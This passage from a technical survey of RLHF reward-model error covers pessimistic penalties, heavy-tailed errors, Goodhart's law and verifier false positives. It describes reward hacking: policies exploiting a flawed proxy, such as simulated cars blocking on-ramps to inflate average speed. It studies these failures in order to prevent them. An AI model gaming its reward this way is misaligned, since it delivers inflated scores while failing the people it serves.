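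Another way to add pessimism is to choose the policy that does best against an unfavorable reward model that still fits the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that this reduces to DPO plus a term for imitating good responses. *Correcting the Mythos* proves that their guarantee can fail unless the set of possible policies is convex, which it isn't for language models.

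### Pessimism by rejection sampling

A developer can apply the chi-squared penalty without training at all. The pessimistic algorithm that Huang and colleagues compared with best-of-N on math problems does this in three steps:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the reference policy, score them, and find the $\tau$ at which the average of $\max\{0, (\hat r - \tau)/\beta\}$ over the sample is 1. This estimates the threshold.
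2. Go through another $N$ responses in turn, accepting each with probability proportional to its value of $\max\{0, (\hat r - \tau)/\beta\}$. A response with the highest possible score is always accepted.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one more random draw if there is none.

With Model 1's scores and $\beta = 0.05$, the threshold is about 0.65. The algorithm always rejects A and B, accepts C 71% of the time and accepts D whenever it appears. On average it accepts one response in seven. D makes up only 0.7% of the accepted responses because the algorithm stops at the first response it accepts, which is nearly always C. Best-of-1,000 compares all 1,000 responses and returns D 63% of the time.

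In this algorithm, $N$ sets only the computing budget, and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. For a fixed $\beta$, the regret guarantee holds for every sufficiently large $N$, so extra samples can't push performance below the guaranteed level. The number of samples needed is roughly the reward range divided by $\beta$. Sampling from the KL-penalized policy in the same way can take exponentially many samples, because the acceptance rate depends on the largest density ratio.

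The pessimistic algorithm needs somewhat more computing than best-of-N. It reaches its best guarantee with a number of samples that grows as $1/\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$, while best-of-N reaches its weaker guarantee with a number that grows as $1/\text{MSE}^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the stronger guarantee with fewer than about $1/\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$ samples.

Their results beyond grade-school math are mixed. On harder math problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy, the pessimistic algorithm raised accuracy by 26.7% with the largest reward model, compared with 21.7% for best-of-N with 8,192 samples. With another reward model, the two methods tied at about 41.5%. On mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the pessimistic algorithm did better with three of the four reward models, but the uncertainties were around five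 or six percentage points.

Choosing $\beta$ is hard in practice for both χPO and the sampling algorithm, because the ideal value depends on the mean squared error and the comparator's coverage coefficient, and a developer usually knows neither. A developer who knew only the error could set $\beta = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$, but the regret bound would then grow with $C^{\pi_c}$ instead of its square root. In the experiments, the researchers chose $\beta$ by trying several values and checking the answers, which requires a reliable check.

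### When a correlation breaks down

Mean squared error is one way to measure how well a reward model works on the reference policy's responses. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use correlation instead. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

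In one example, a few autonomous cars in a traffic simulator are meant to reduce everyone's commute time. Average speed is a sensible proxy because faster driving normally means shorter commutes. However, cars trained to maximize average speed block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moves freely and raises the average, but the cars behind the blockage never arrive.

A high correlation does not prevent this. Model 1 has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward under the reference policy, yet full optimization lowers the true reward from 0.61 to 0. Model 2, which swaps the scores of the two most common responses, has a correlation of only 0.83, but full optimization raises the true reward to 0.9. Correlation under the reference policy has the same weakness here as ranking accuracy.

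Adding the coverage coefficient makes the correlation more useful. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,(C^\pi - 1)}\right)$$

where $\hat J$ is a policy's average proxy reward, and $\sigma_*$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average can't rise by more than $\sqrt{C^\pi - 1}$ standard deviations when the policy changes.

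For Model 1, the formula guarantees that always answering C gains at least 0.23 over the reference policy, and the actual gain is 0.29. For always answering D, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.62, and the actual loss is 0.61. A developer who maximized the formula's right-hand side would avoid D, because D's higher score is too small to offset its coverage coefficient of 1,000.

The right-hand side is zero for the reference policy, so maximizing it exactly can't lead to reward hacking as defined here. Maximizing it doesn't guarantee an improvement, since there may be no policy that makes it positive. The right penalty strength depends on $\rho$, which a developer has to estimate by comparing the proxy with true rewards.

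In sequential problems, $C^\pi$ compares how often two policies visit each state and action. Penalizing only differences in actions can miss large changes in the states visited. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Visit frequencies have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' visits and used its output to estimate the ratio of their frequencies.

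The penalties were tested in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose results are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
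| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Small grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | n/a | n/a |

Every proxy led to reward hacking without a penalty. Outside the grid world, whether the penalty used KL or chi-squared mattered less than whether it applied to actions or to state visits. The best result on the pandemic task, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on state visits alone. For the language model, where penalizing actions and penalizing visits are equivalent, chi-squared's advantage was 0.13, less than the 0.27 by which KL results varied between runs. The distinction between actions and visits may matter more for language models that act as agents over many steps, since small changes in their actions can lead to very different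 situations.

### Labeling the current policy's responses

The alternative to a penalty is to label new responses from the current policy. Suppose that policy is best-of-1,000 with Model 1's scores, so 63% of its responses are D. A sample of ten will almost certainly include D, and labeling them would expose the error. With responses from the reference policy, it would take about 700 labels to have an even chance of seeing D at least once.

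New labels let developers measure the error in the regret bound on the current policy's responses instead of the reference policy's. If the next policy differs only slightly from the current one, its coverage coefficient relative to the current policy is close to 1, so a small measured error means a small error on the responses the next policy will give. But the comparator's coverage can get worse. If the current policy nearly always answers D, few of the new labels will cover C, which is a reason to keep the old comparisons in the training data.

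Samples from the current policy are useful even without labels, because they can be used to measure how far the policy has moved, though not whether the rewards are right. DPO applies its KL penalty only through the responses in its dataset. Song and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can therefore put probability on responses outside the dataset, with no limit on the KL divergence. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty calculated from the current policy's own samples. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

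*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes DPO repeated in rounds, each using labeled comparisons of the latest policy's responses. If the first batch is large enough, the next policy is closer to the target, which here is the best policy under a KL penalty. The new policy's responses then cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative and the error shrinks again.

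To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, this procedure needs on the order of $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, where $C$ is a coverage coefficient based on response features. In the worst case, any method that samples only from the reference policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $C$ is multiplied by about 5 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Each batch must still exceed a minimum size that depends on coverage, so a very poor reference policy still requires many comparisons. Kim and colleagues also show that carefully choosing which responses to compare can remove the dependence on coverage and reach the target error in two rounds.

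The theorem assumes that policies have a simple form based on known features, and that labels depend on the true reward as the Bradley-Terry model describes. Random disagreement between labelers fits the second assumption and averages out with more data.

An imperfect reward model can help decide where to collect labels. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, consider several existing reward models and the policy that is optimal for each under a KL penalty. They define a policy's value as its average true reward minus the penalty, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between its value and the best possible. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the coverage coefficient of the truly optimal policy relative to any of these policies is at most

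$$1 + \kappa\,\frac{\Delta}{\lambda}, \qquad \kappa \approx e^{2R/\lambda}$$

With a penalty, a policy whose value is close to the best possible must often give the same responses as the optimal policy, even if it was trained on the wrong rewards. This suggests collecting labels for responses from whichever policy currently has the highest value. Without a penalty, a policy with nearly the best value may never give the optimal policy's responses, because two policies can have almost the same value while always giving different responses.

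The strength of the bound depends on the size of $\kappa$. With $R = 1$ and a value gap of 0.1, the upper limit on the coverage coefficient is about 1.9 when $\lambda = 1$, but nearly 500 million when $\lambda = 0.1$. The guarantee is strong only where the penalty already keeps all the policies close to the reference policy.

### Adapting without new labels

Retraining a full reward model in every round is expensive, and so is asking people for more comparisons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called R2M, in which the reward model receives the policy's internal activations as well as its text. After each policy update, R2M adjusts only the small part of the reward model that combines these inputs and produces the score.

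With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat responses, from 28.4% to 34.5%. In the same experiment, the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. On Reddit summaries with another model, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Feeding in the activations without updating the reward model produced a worse policy than ordinary training, so the updates were essential.

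But R2M gets no new information about what people prefer. For each prompt, it takes the responses that its own scores rank highest and lowest and trains on them as if a labeler had preferred the top one. If the top response is like D, this update increases the error. The experiments show the method can improve results overall, but they do not test whether it corrects a systematic overestimate that the policy has learned to exploit. The gain in accuracy can't show this either, because it was measured on a fixed test set.

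AI labelers can cause the same problem. If an AI judge also overrates D, every new label on D reinforces the mistake, and the reward model can match the judge perfectly on the policy's responses while still being wrong about the true reward. Kim and colleagues warn that repeatedly training on one AI annotator's labels can lead to overfitting or degenerate behavior. Having people, or a judge with different weaknesses, label a sample of the policy's highest-scoring responses would reveal more than collecting more labels from the same judge.

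## Do a few very large errors matter more than many small ones?

In the example with four responses, Model 1 and Model 3 have almost the same mean squared error, but only Model 1, which has one large error, causes any loss. A real language model can give too many responses to list, so we have to compare reward models by the *tail* of their error distribution, which is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

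### Light and heavy tails

Let $e$ be the reward error on a response drawn from the reference policy. Two possible tails are

$$P(e > t) = e^{-t} \quad \text{(exponential)}, \qquad P(e > t) = t^{-3} \ \text{ for } t \ge 1 \quad \text{(power law)}$$

Typical errors are around 1 with both the exponential tail and the power law. Errors above 10 occur once in 22,000 responses with the exponential tail and once in 1,000 with the power law. Errors above 100 occur once in $10^{43}$ responses with the exponential tail and once in a million with the power law.

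A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if $P(e > t)$ eventually exceeds every decaying exponential. The power law is heavy-tailed, while exponential and normal distributions are light-tailed.

### How a policy can exploit a heavy tail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty cannot control heavy-tailed error. Let $p$ be the reference policy's probability of giving a response with an error above $t$. A new policy raises that probability to $\delta$ without changing the relative proportions among responses above $t$ or among those below it.

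If $\delta$ is much larger than $p$, the average error rises by roughly $\delta t$ or more, since the policy has moved about $\delta$ of its probability to responses with errors above $t$. The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \delta \log\frac{\delta}{p} + (1-\delta)\log\frac{1-\delta}{1-p} \;\le\; \delta \log\frac{1}{p}$$

Let $\delta = 1/\sqrt{t}$, so the gain is about $\sqrt{t}$ or more. With the power law, $\log(1/p)$ is $3\log t$, and the KL divergence is at most $3\log t/\sqrt{t}$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows. With the exponential tail, $\log(1/p)$ is $t$, and the KL divergence grows like $\sqrt{t}$, as fast as the gain.

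| $t$ | $\delta$ | Gain, power law | KL, power law | Gain, exponential | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 150 | 0.22 | 100 | 99.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A policy with a KL divergence of 0.034 can raise the average error by at most 0.28 if the errors are exponential, but by any amount if they follow a power law. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that for any heavy-tailed error distribution, some policy raises the average error by an arbitrarily large amount with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For a light-tailed distribution, they show that the largest possible increase shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does.

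The error gives the policy an enormous proxy reward but barely changes its true reward. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving a fraction $\delta$ of the probability changes their average by at most $\delta$. Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy remains about as good as the reference policy it started from.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics. In the last row of the table, the reference policy produces an exploited response once in $10^{18}$ draws, so policy gradient would be very unlikely to sample one and start reinforcing it.

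### Light tails help only under further assumptions

Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result. If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

This result assumes that an optimal policy exists at every penalty strength, which is false for exponential errors. The table shows that each unit of gain requires about one unit of KL divergence, so if the penalty strength $\lambda$ is below 1, the gain exceeds the penalty and the objective has no maximum. Normally distributed errors don't have this problem. With a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by $g$ requires a KL divergence of at least $g^2/2$, so even a weak penalty eventually outweighs the gain.

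The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, but their spread depends on the true reward.

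Suppose we keep only responses with a proxy reward above 6. An excellent response passes only if its true reward is that high, which happens about once in a billion draws. A mediocre one passes if the error is large enough, which happens about once in a thousand, so almost all the responses we keep are mediocre. As the threshold rises, their average true reward approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better mediocre responses need smaller errors to pass. With independent errors of this kind, the average would have grown without limit.

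Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward shouldn't cause the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on the true reward, though they also consider that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

### Useless or harmful

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They tell the two apart by the correlation between the measure and the goal among the options with the highest measured values, which is near zero in the weak form and negative in the strong form.

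When the error is independent of the true reward, the shape of the error distribution's tail determines which form occurs. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A perfect response (true reward 1) passes a proxy-reward threshold of $m$ if its error exceeds $m - 1$, and a worthless one (true reward 0) passes if its error exceeds $m$. The table shows how many times more likely the perfect response is to pass. The normally distributed errors have a standard deviation of 1.

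| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | $10^{43}$ | 2.7 | 1.03 |

With normal errors, raising the selection threshold favors good responses more and more strongly. With exponential errors, good responses keep a constant advantage, so the average true reward of the selected responses stays at 0.58 however high the threshold, a result called weak Goodhart. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears as the threshold rises. The average true reward is 0.67 at a threshold of 2, falls to 0.53 at 10, and approaches 0.5, the average without selection. This is called strong Goodhart, and the average true reward rises and then falls, as in overoptimization.

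El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the negative correlation by how far responses overshoot the threshold. If a power-law error exceeds $x$, it does so on average by an amount proportional to $x$. Worse responses need larger errors to pass the threshold, so the ones that pass tend to do so by a wider margin. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to the worst of the selected responses.

Selection can do harm even when the measure correlates closely with the goal. For evenly spread goals and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become harmful once it keeps less than a fraction $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ of the options, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, that threshold is the top 14%, about as selective as best-of-7. By this estimate, safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

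How much very large errors matter depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's. If both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between the score and the goal among the top options approaches 1, because an extremely high score then most likely comes from an extremely good option.

### When errors depend on the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a worst case in which the error is not independent of the goal. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance separately for good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

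Majka and El-Mhamdi (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, 2025) studied dependence more systematically and based their definitions on the goal's value instead of its correlation with the measure. They call Goodhart's law *benign* if the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum, *weak* if the goal stays below its maximum, and *strong* if it falls to its minimum. The power-law example above, where the average true reward returns to 0.5, is only weak by this definition.

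When true reward and error are jointly normal, the average true reward of responses with a proxy reward above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,m$$

where $a$ is the variance of the true reward, $b$ is the variance of the error and $c$ is their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that $a$ is larger than $b$, which makes the fraction positive for every possible $c$. The effect is therefore benign with or without dependence.

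Without that assumption, dependence can be harmful even here. If $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy reward lowers the true reward by a quarter of a point. But such a reward model would be wrong from the start. When the error is jointly normal, the relationship between proxy and true reward is a straight line, so the true reward can't rise first and fall later.

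In their heavy-tailed example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, contrary to the intuition that heavier tails are worse. The goal is at least 0, and worse options tend to have larger errors. Overall, the error exceeds $x$ with probability $(\eta/x)^k$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $k$ means a lighter tail. As selection gets stricter ($m$ increases), the goal falls to zero in proportion to $(\eta/m)^k$. At $m = 10\eta$, the goal is about 0.01 for $k = 2$ and 0.0001 for $k = 4$. This happens because when large errors are rarer, an option has to be even worse to have one.

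### What the scores of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with Starling alone. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how heavy the tail is. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens.

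Samples of this size contain little information about responses rarer than one in 10,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence they found got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its probability under the chat model was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in reward. A more powerful search might find a more damaging sequence.

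Newer measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores a Skywork reward model gave to a small model's work on competition mathematics problems. In nine examples beyond its main two, the overall distributions were lopsided or had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. Its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially in one set and used adversarial token attacks in another.

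Estimates of tail shape can easily be wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested them on toxicity scores, not reward models. They measure shape with a *tail index*, which is about 0 for exponential-like tails and positive for power laws. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 when measured on 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 on 30,000 prompts.

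The toxicity scores were probabilities, and the index estimated from them was between 0.9 and 1.2 for four language models. An index of 1 or more implies an infinite average, which is impossible for scores that can't exceed 1. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0, indicating light tails.

All these studies measure the tail of the scores, not the tail of the errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if the true reward also had heavy tails that cancelled them out. But light-tailed errors can still do harm if they depend on the true reward, so comparing the scores of good and bad responses is more informative.

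Huang and colleagues compare scores this way in plots for a single math problem, but the plots don't include a tail index estimate, and one problem is too few to generalize from.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more.

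This pattern can make best-of-N fail even if all the scores are normally distributed. Let correct responses have mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and incorrect ones $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ normal scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the mean matters most for small $n$ and the standard deviation for large $n$. If $\mu_c > \mu_w$ but $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, the best incorrect response catches up with the best correct one after about $n^*$ samples, where

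$$\log n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Beyond that point, accuracy eventually falls toward zero. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, $n^*$ is about 3,000. Raising the larger standard deviation to 1.5 lowers $n^*$ to 7. The formula is rough, especially for small $n$, and leaves out how often the model answers correctly.

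Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a rule for when to stop sampling. They fitted two normal distributions to the scores and assumed the one with the higher mean represents correct answers, so the rule doesn't need correctness labels. With the reward model that failed most often, the rule improved accuracy on the problems where the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N declined.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so replacing every score with its exponential can turn a light tail into a heavy one without changing any selection. Best-of-N's results therefore depend on whether good or bad responses dominate the top scores, and the heaviness of the score distribution is not informative by itself. A KL-penalized policy depends on the size of the scores, so the same transformation could ruin it.

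### Do bounded scores solve the problem?

Many reward models have bounded outputs. Even one without an explicit bound has a highest possible score, because its limited input length allows only finitely many inputs. So no real error distribution is strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this but treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed curve up to its limit.

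The bound helps less the further the policy moves. If all errors lie within a range of width $R$, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average error can't rise by more than $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For $R = 1$ and a KL divergence of 0.034, that limit is 0.13, so large gains are impossible when the policy moves this little. At a KL divergence of 2, slightly more than that of best-of-16, the limit is 1, which equals $R$ and so restricts nothing. Model 1's scores never exceed 1, and it still causes nearly the largest possible loss.

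A heavy tail also matters little when the range is narrow. With the power law above, moving 10% of the probability to errors above 10 raises the average error by 1.35 at a KL divergence of 0.37. With exponential errors, the best policy at the same divergence raises it by 1.1, which is not much less. With a threshold of $t = 100$ instead of 10, the corresponding gains are 15 and 2.2.

The shape of the score distribution near the maximum may be useful even when scores are bounded. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) takes scores between 0 and 1, applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − score), and uses the result to adapt its selection strategy to each prompt.

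The error can be unbounded even when the reward model's score is bounded, because the true reward may have a long lower tail. If a response would cause serious harm and has a true reward of −100, but the reward model gives it 0.9, the error is 100.9. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the upper tail of the error is then essentially the lower tail of the true reward. Training doesn't particularly favor this response, since many harmless ones score just as well, but it doesn't discourage it either.

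Clipping scores to a fixed range can introduce new errors when the true rewards are heavy-tailed, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent's profits. If the agent's rewards were clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one would receive the same reward, so training wouldn't teach the agent to avoid the ruinous loss more strongly.

### When a chi-squared penalty is enough

The chi-squared penalty can control heavy-tailed errors without any bound on the scores, because it increases with the coverage coefficient. The policies in the first table have KL divergences of 1.06, 0.22 and 0.034 with power-law errors, but their coverage coefficients are about $10^4$, $10^8$ and $10^{12}$. The proxy reward grows with $\sqrt{t}$ and the penalty with $t^2$, so the penalty soon exceeds the reward gained by exploiting the tail.

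The general argument uses the earlier inequality $\mathbb{E}_\pi[|e|] \le \sqrt{C^\pi \cdot \text{MSE}}$, which requires only a finite mean squared error, although Huang and colleagues assume bounded rewards in their theorems. Errors that follow the power law with exponent 3 have a mean squared error of 3, so a chi-squared penalty of any strength limits how much the policy can gain from them.

The chi-squared penalty no longer gives this protection if the mean squared error is infinite, as it is for power laws with a tail exponent of 2 or less. Suppose that $P(e > t) = t^{-1.5}$ and a policy moves $\delta = t^{-0.9}$ of its probability past $t$. As $t$ increases, the gain grows like $t^{0.1}$ while the penalty shrinks like $t^{-0.3}$, so the policy can exploit the tail just as it could under a KL penalty.

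Zhang and colleagues study stricter penalties based on the Rényi divergence, which raises the density ratio to an adjustable power. Order 2 corresponds to chi-squared, and higher orders can handle heavier tails. An order-$\alpha$ limit requires the average of $|e|^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ to be finite, so order 4 would be enough for the exponent of 1.5. In their experiments with artificially heavy tails and token attacks, higher-order penalties kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

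A finite mean squared error can still be hard to measure. If errors follow a power law with an exponent of 2.1, their mean square is 21, but nearly two-thirds of that comes from errors so large that they occur less than once in 10,000 responses. A developer who checked 10,000 responses would usually underestimate the mean squared error badly and then choose too weak a penalty.

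## Are overestimates worse than underestimates?

Overestimates and underestimates are easiest to compare in verifiers, whose rewards are pass or fail. An overestimate is then a false positive, and an underestimate is a false negative. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that are correct. The *false positive rate* $a$ is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the *false negative rate* $b$ is the share of correct responses that it rejects.

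### The limit of best-of-N

Accepted responses all get the same score, so best-of-N has to choose among them at random. Of all responses, a share $p(1-b)$ are correct and accepted, and a share $a(1-p)$ are wrong and accepted. As $N$ grows, the sample almost certainly contains an accepted response, and the chance that the chosen one is correct approaches

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + a(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $a = 0.1$, the limit is 71% if there are no false negatives and 56% if the verifier rejects half of the correct responses. With no false positives, it is 100% for any $b$ below 1. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives limit accuracy however much computing a developer uses for sampling.

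Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, also give a formula for finite $N$, in which best-of-N picks at random if the verifier rejects everything. For $p = 0.2$, it gives these accuracies:

| False positive rate | False negative rate | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 52% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
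| 10% | 50% | 20% | 36% | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| 0% | 50% | 20% | 42% | 84% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0% | 90% | 20% | 25% | 41% | 78% | 100% |

False negatives alone only slow best-of-N down, though sometimes by a lot. At $N = 16$, a verifier that rejects 90% of correct responses does much worse than one that accepts 10% of wrong ones, but by $N = 64$ it does better.

When a system gets only one attempt, false negatives can make a verifier worse than no verifier. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a coding agent resolved 32.5% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. The figure fell to 25.1% when a language model checked each patch and the system submitted nothing after a rejection. This comparison treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch. When wrong answers are worse than no answer, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often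 below 10.

Agrawal and colleagues present the asymmetry as a theorem in which false positives alone limit the accuracy a policy can reach, while false negatives alone only slow its progress. But most verifiers make both kinds of error. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the limit by $p(1-b)$ shows that the limit depends on the two error rates only through the ratio $a/(1-b)$. If there are any false positives, halving the acceptance rate for correct responses therefore lowers the limit as much as doubling the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

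### Trading false positives for false negatives

Agrawal and colleagues study process reward models, which score each step of a solution. On one benchmark, a leading model accepted 69% of wrong steps and rejected only 4% of correct ones. They trace this imbalance partly to training data in which 73% of labeled steps are correct, although only 14% of complete solutions are. Their training method, PRISM, uses pairs of correct and incorrect next steps. Many of the incorrect steps come from later in the same solution, so they are plausible but premature.

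PRISM lowered the false positive rate to 47% and raised the false negative rate to 13%. The ratio $a/(1-b)$ fell from 0.72 to 0.54, so this trade should help best-of-N. If the rates were the same for whole responses and $p$ were 0.2, the limit would rise from 26% to 32%. Best-of-N accuracy improved in the experiments, but they added up the scores of all samples with the same answer, which the theorem does not cover.

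Agrawal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. The policy scored 42.5% on grade-school math with PRISM and 31.2% with the original reward model. With PRISM, it gained 6 points on one set of competition problems and lost about 1 point on another. PRISM is also better overall at evaluating steps, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fewer false positives.

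Both reward models may have damaged the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, lists a model of the same size whose grade-school math accuracy fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied its reward. If this was the same run, PRISM only limited the loss of accuracy.

### Errors that many judges share

Checking each response several times and taking a majority vote should lower both error rates if the errors are random. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges, picking one at random for each check. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine checks instead of one cut the rate of accepting wrong answers by a quarter. Accuracy with 64 samples rose by 4.8 points.

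On competition mathematics, the extra checks did not usefully improve accuracy, which changed by no more than 0.3 points. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers more likely to be accepted. Increasing the checks from one to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones.

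### Why random errors do less harm in training

Training can exceed the accuracy limit of best-of-N because it selects responses repeatedly. If a verifier accepts wrong responses at rate $a$ and rejects correct ones at rate $b$, choosing among accepted responses multiplies the odds of a correct one by $(1-b)/a$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, the odds grow fivefold, which raises accuracy from 20% to 56%. If a policy learned to imitate the selected responses and we repeated the procedure with the new policy, accuracy would reach 86% and then 97%. Further rounds would bring accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%, as long as the verifier accepted correct responses more often than wrong ones and its error rates stayed the same.

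Policy gradient behaves similarly. Correct responses receive an average reward of $1-b$ and wrong ones an average of $a$, so the difference is

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

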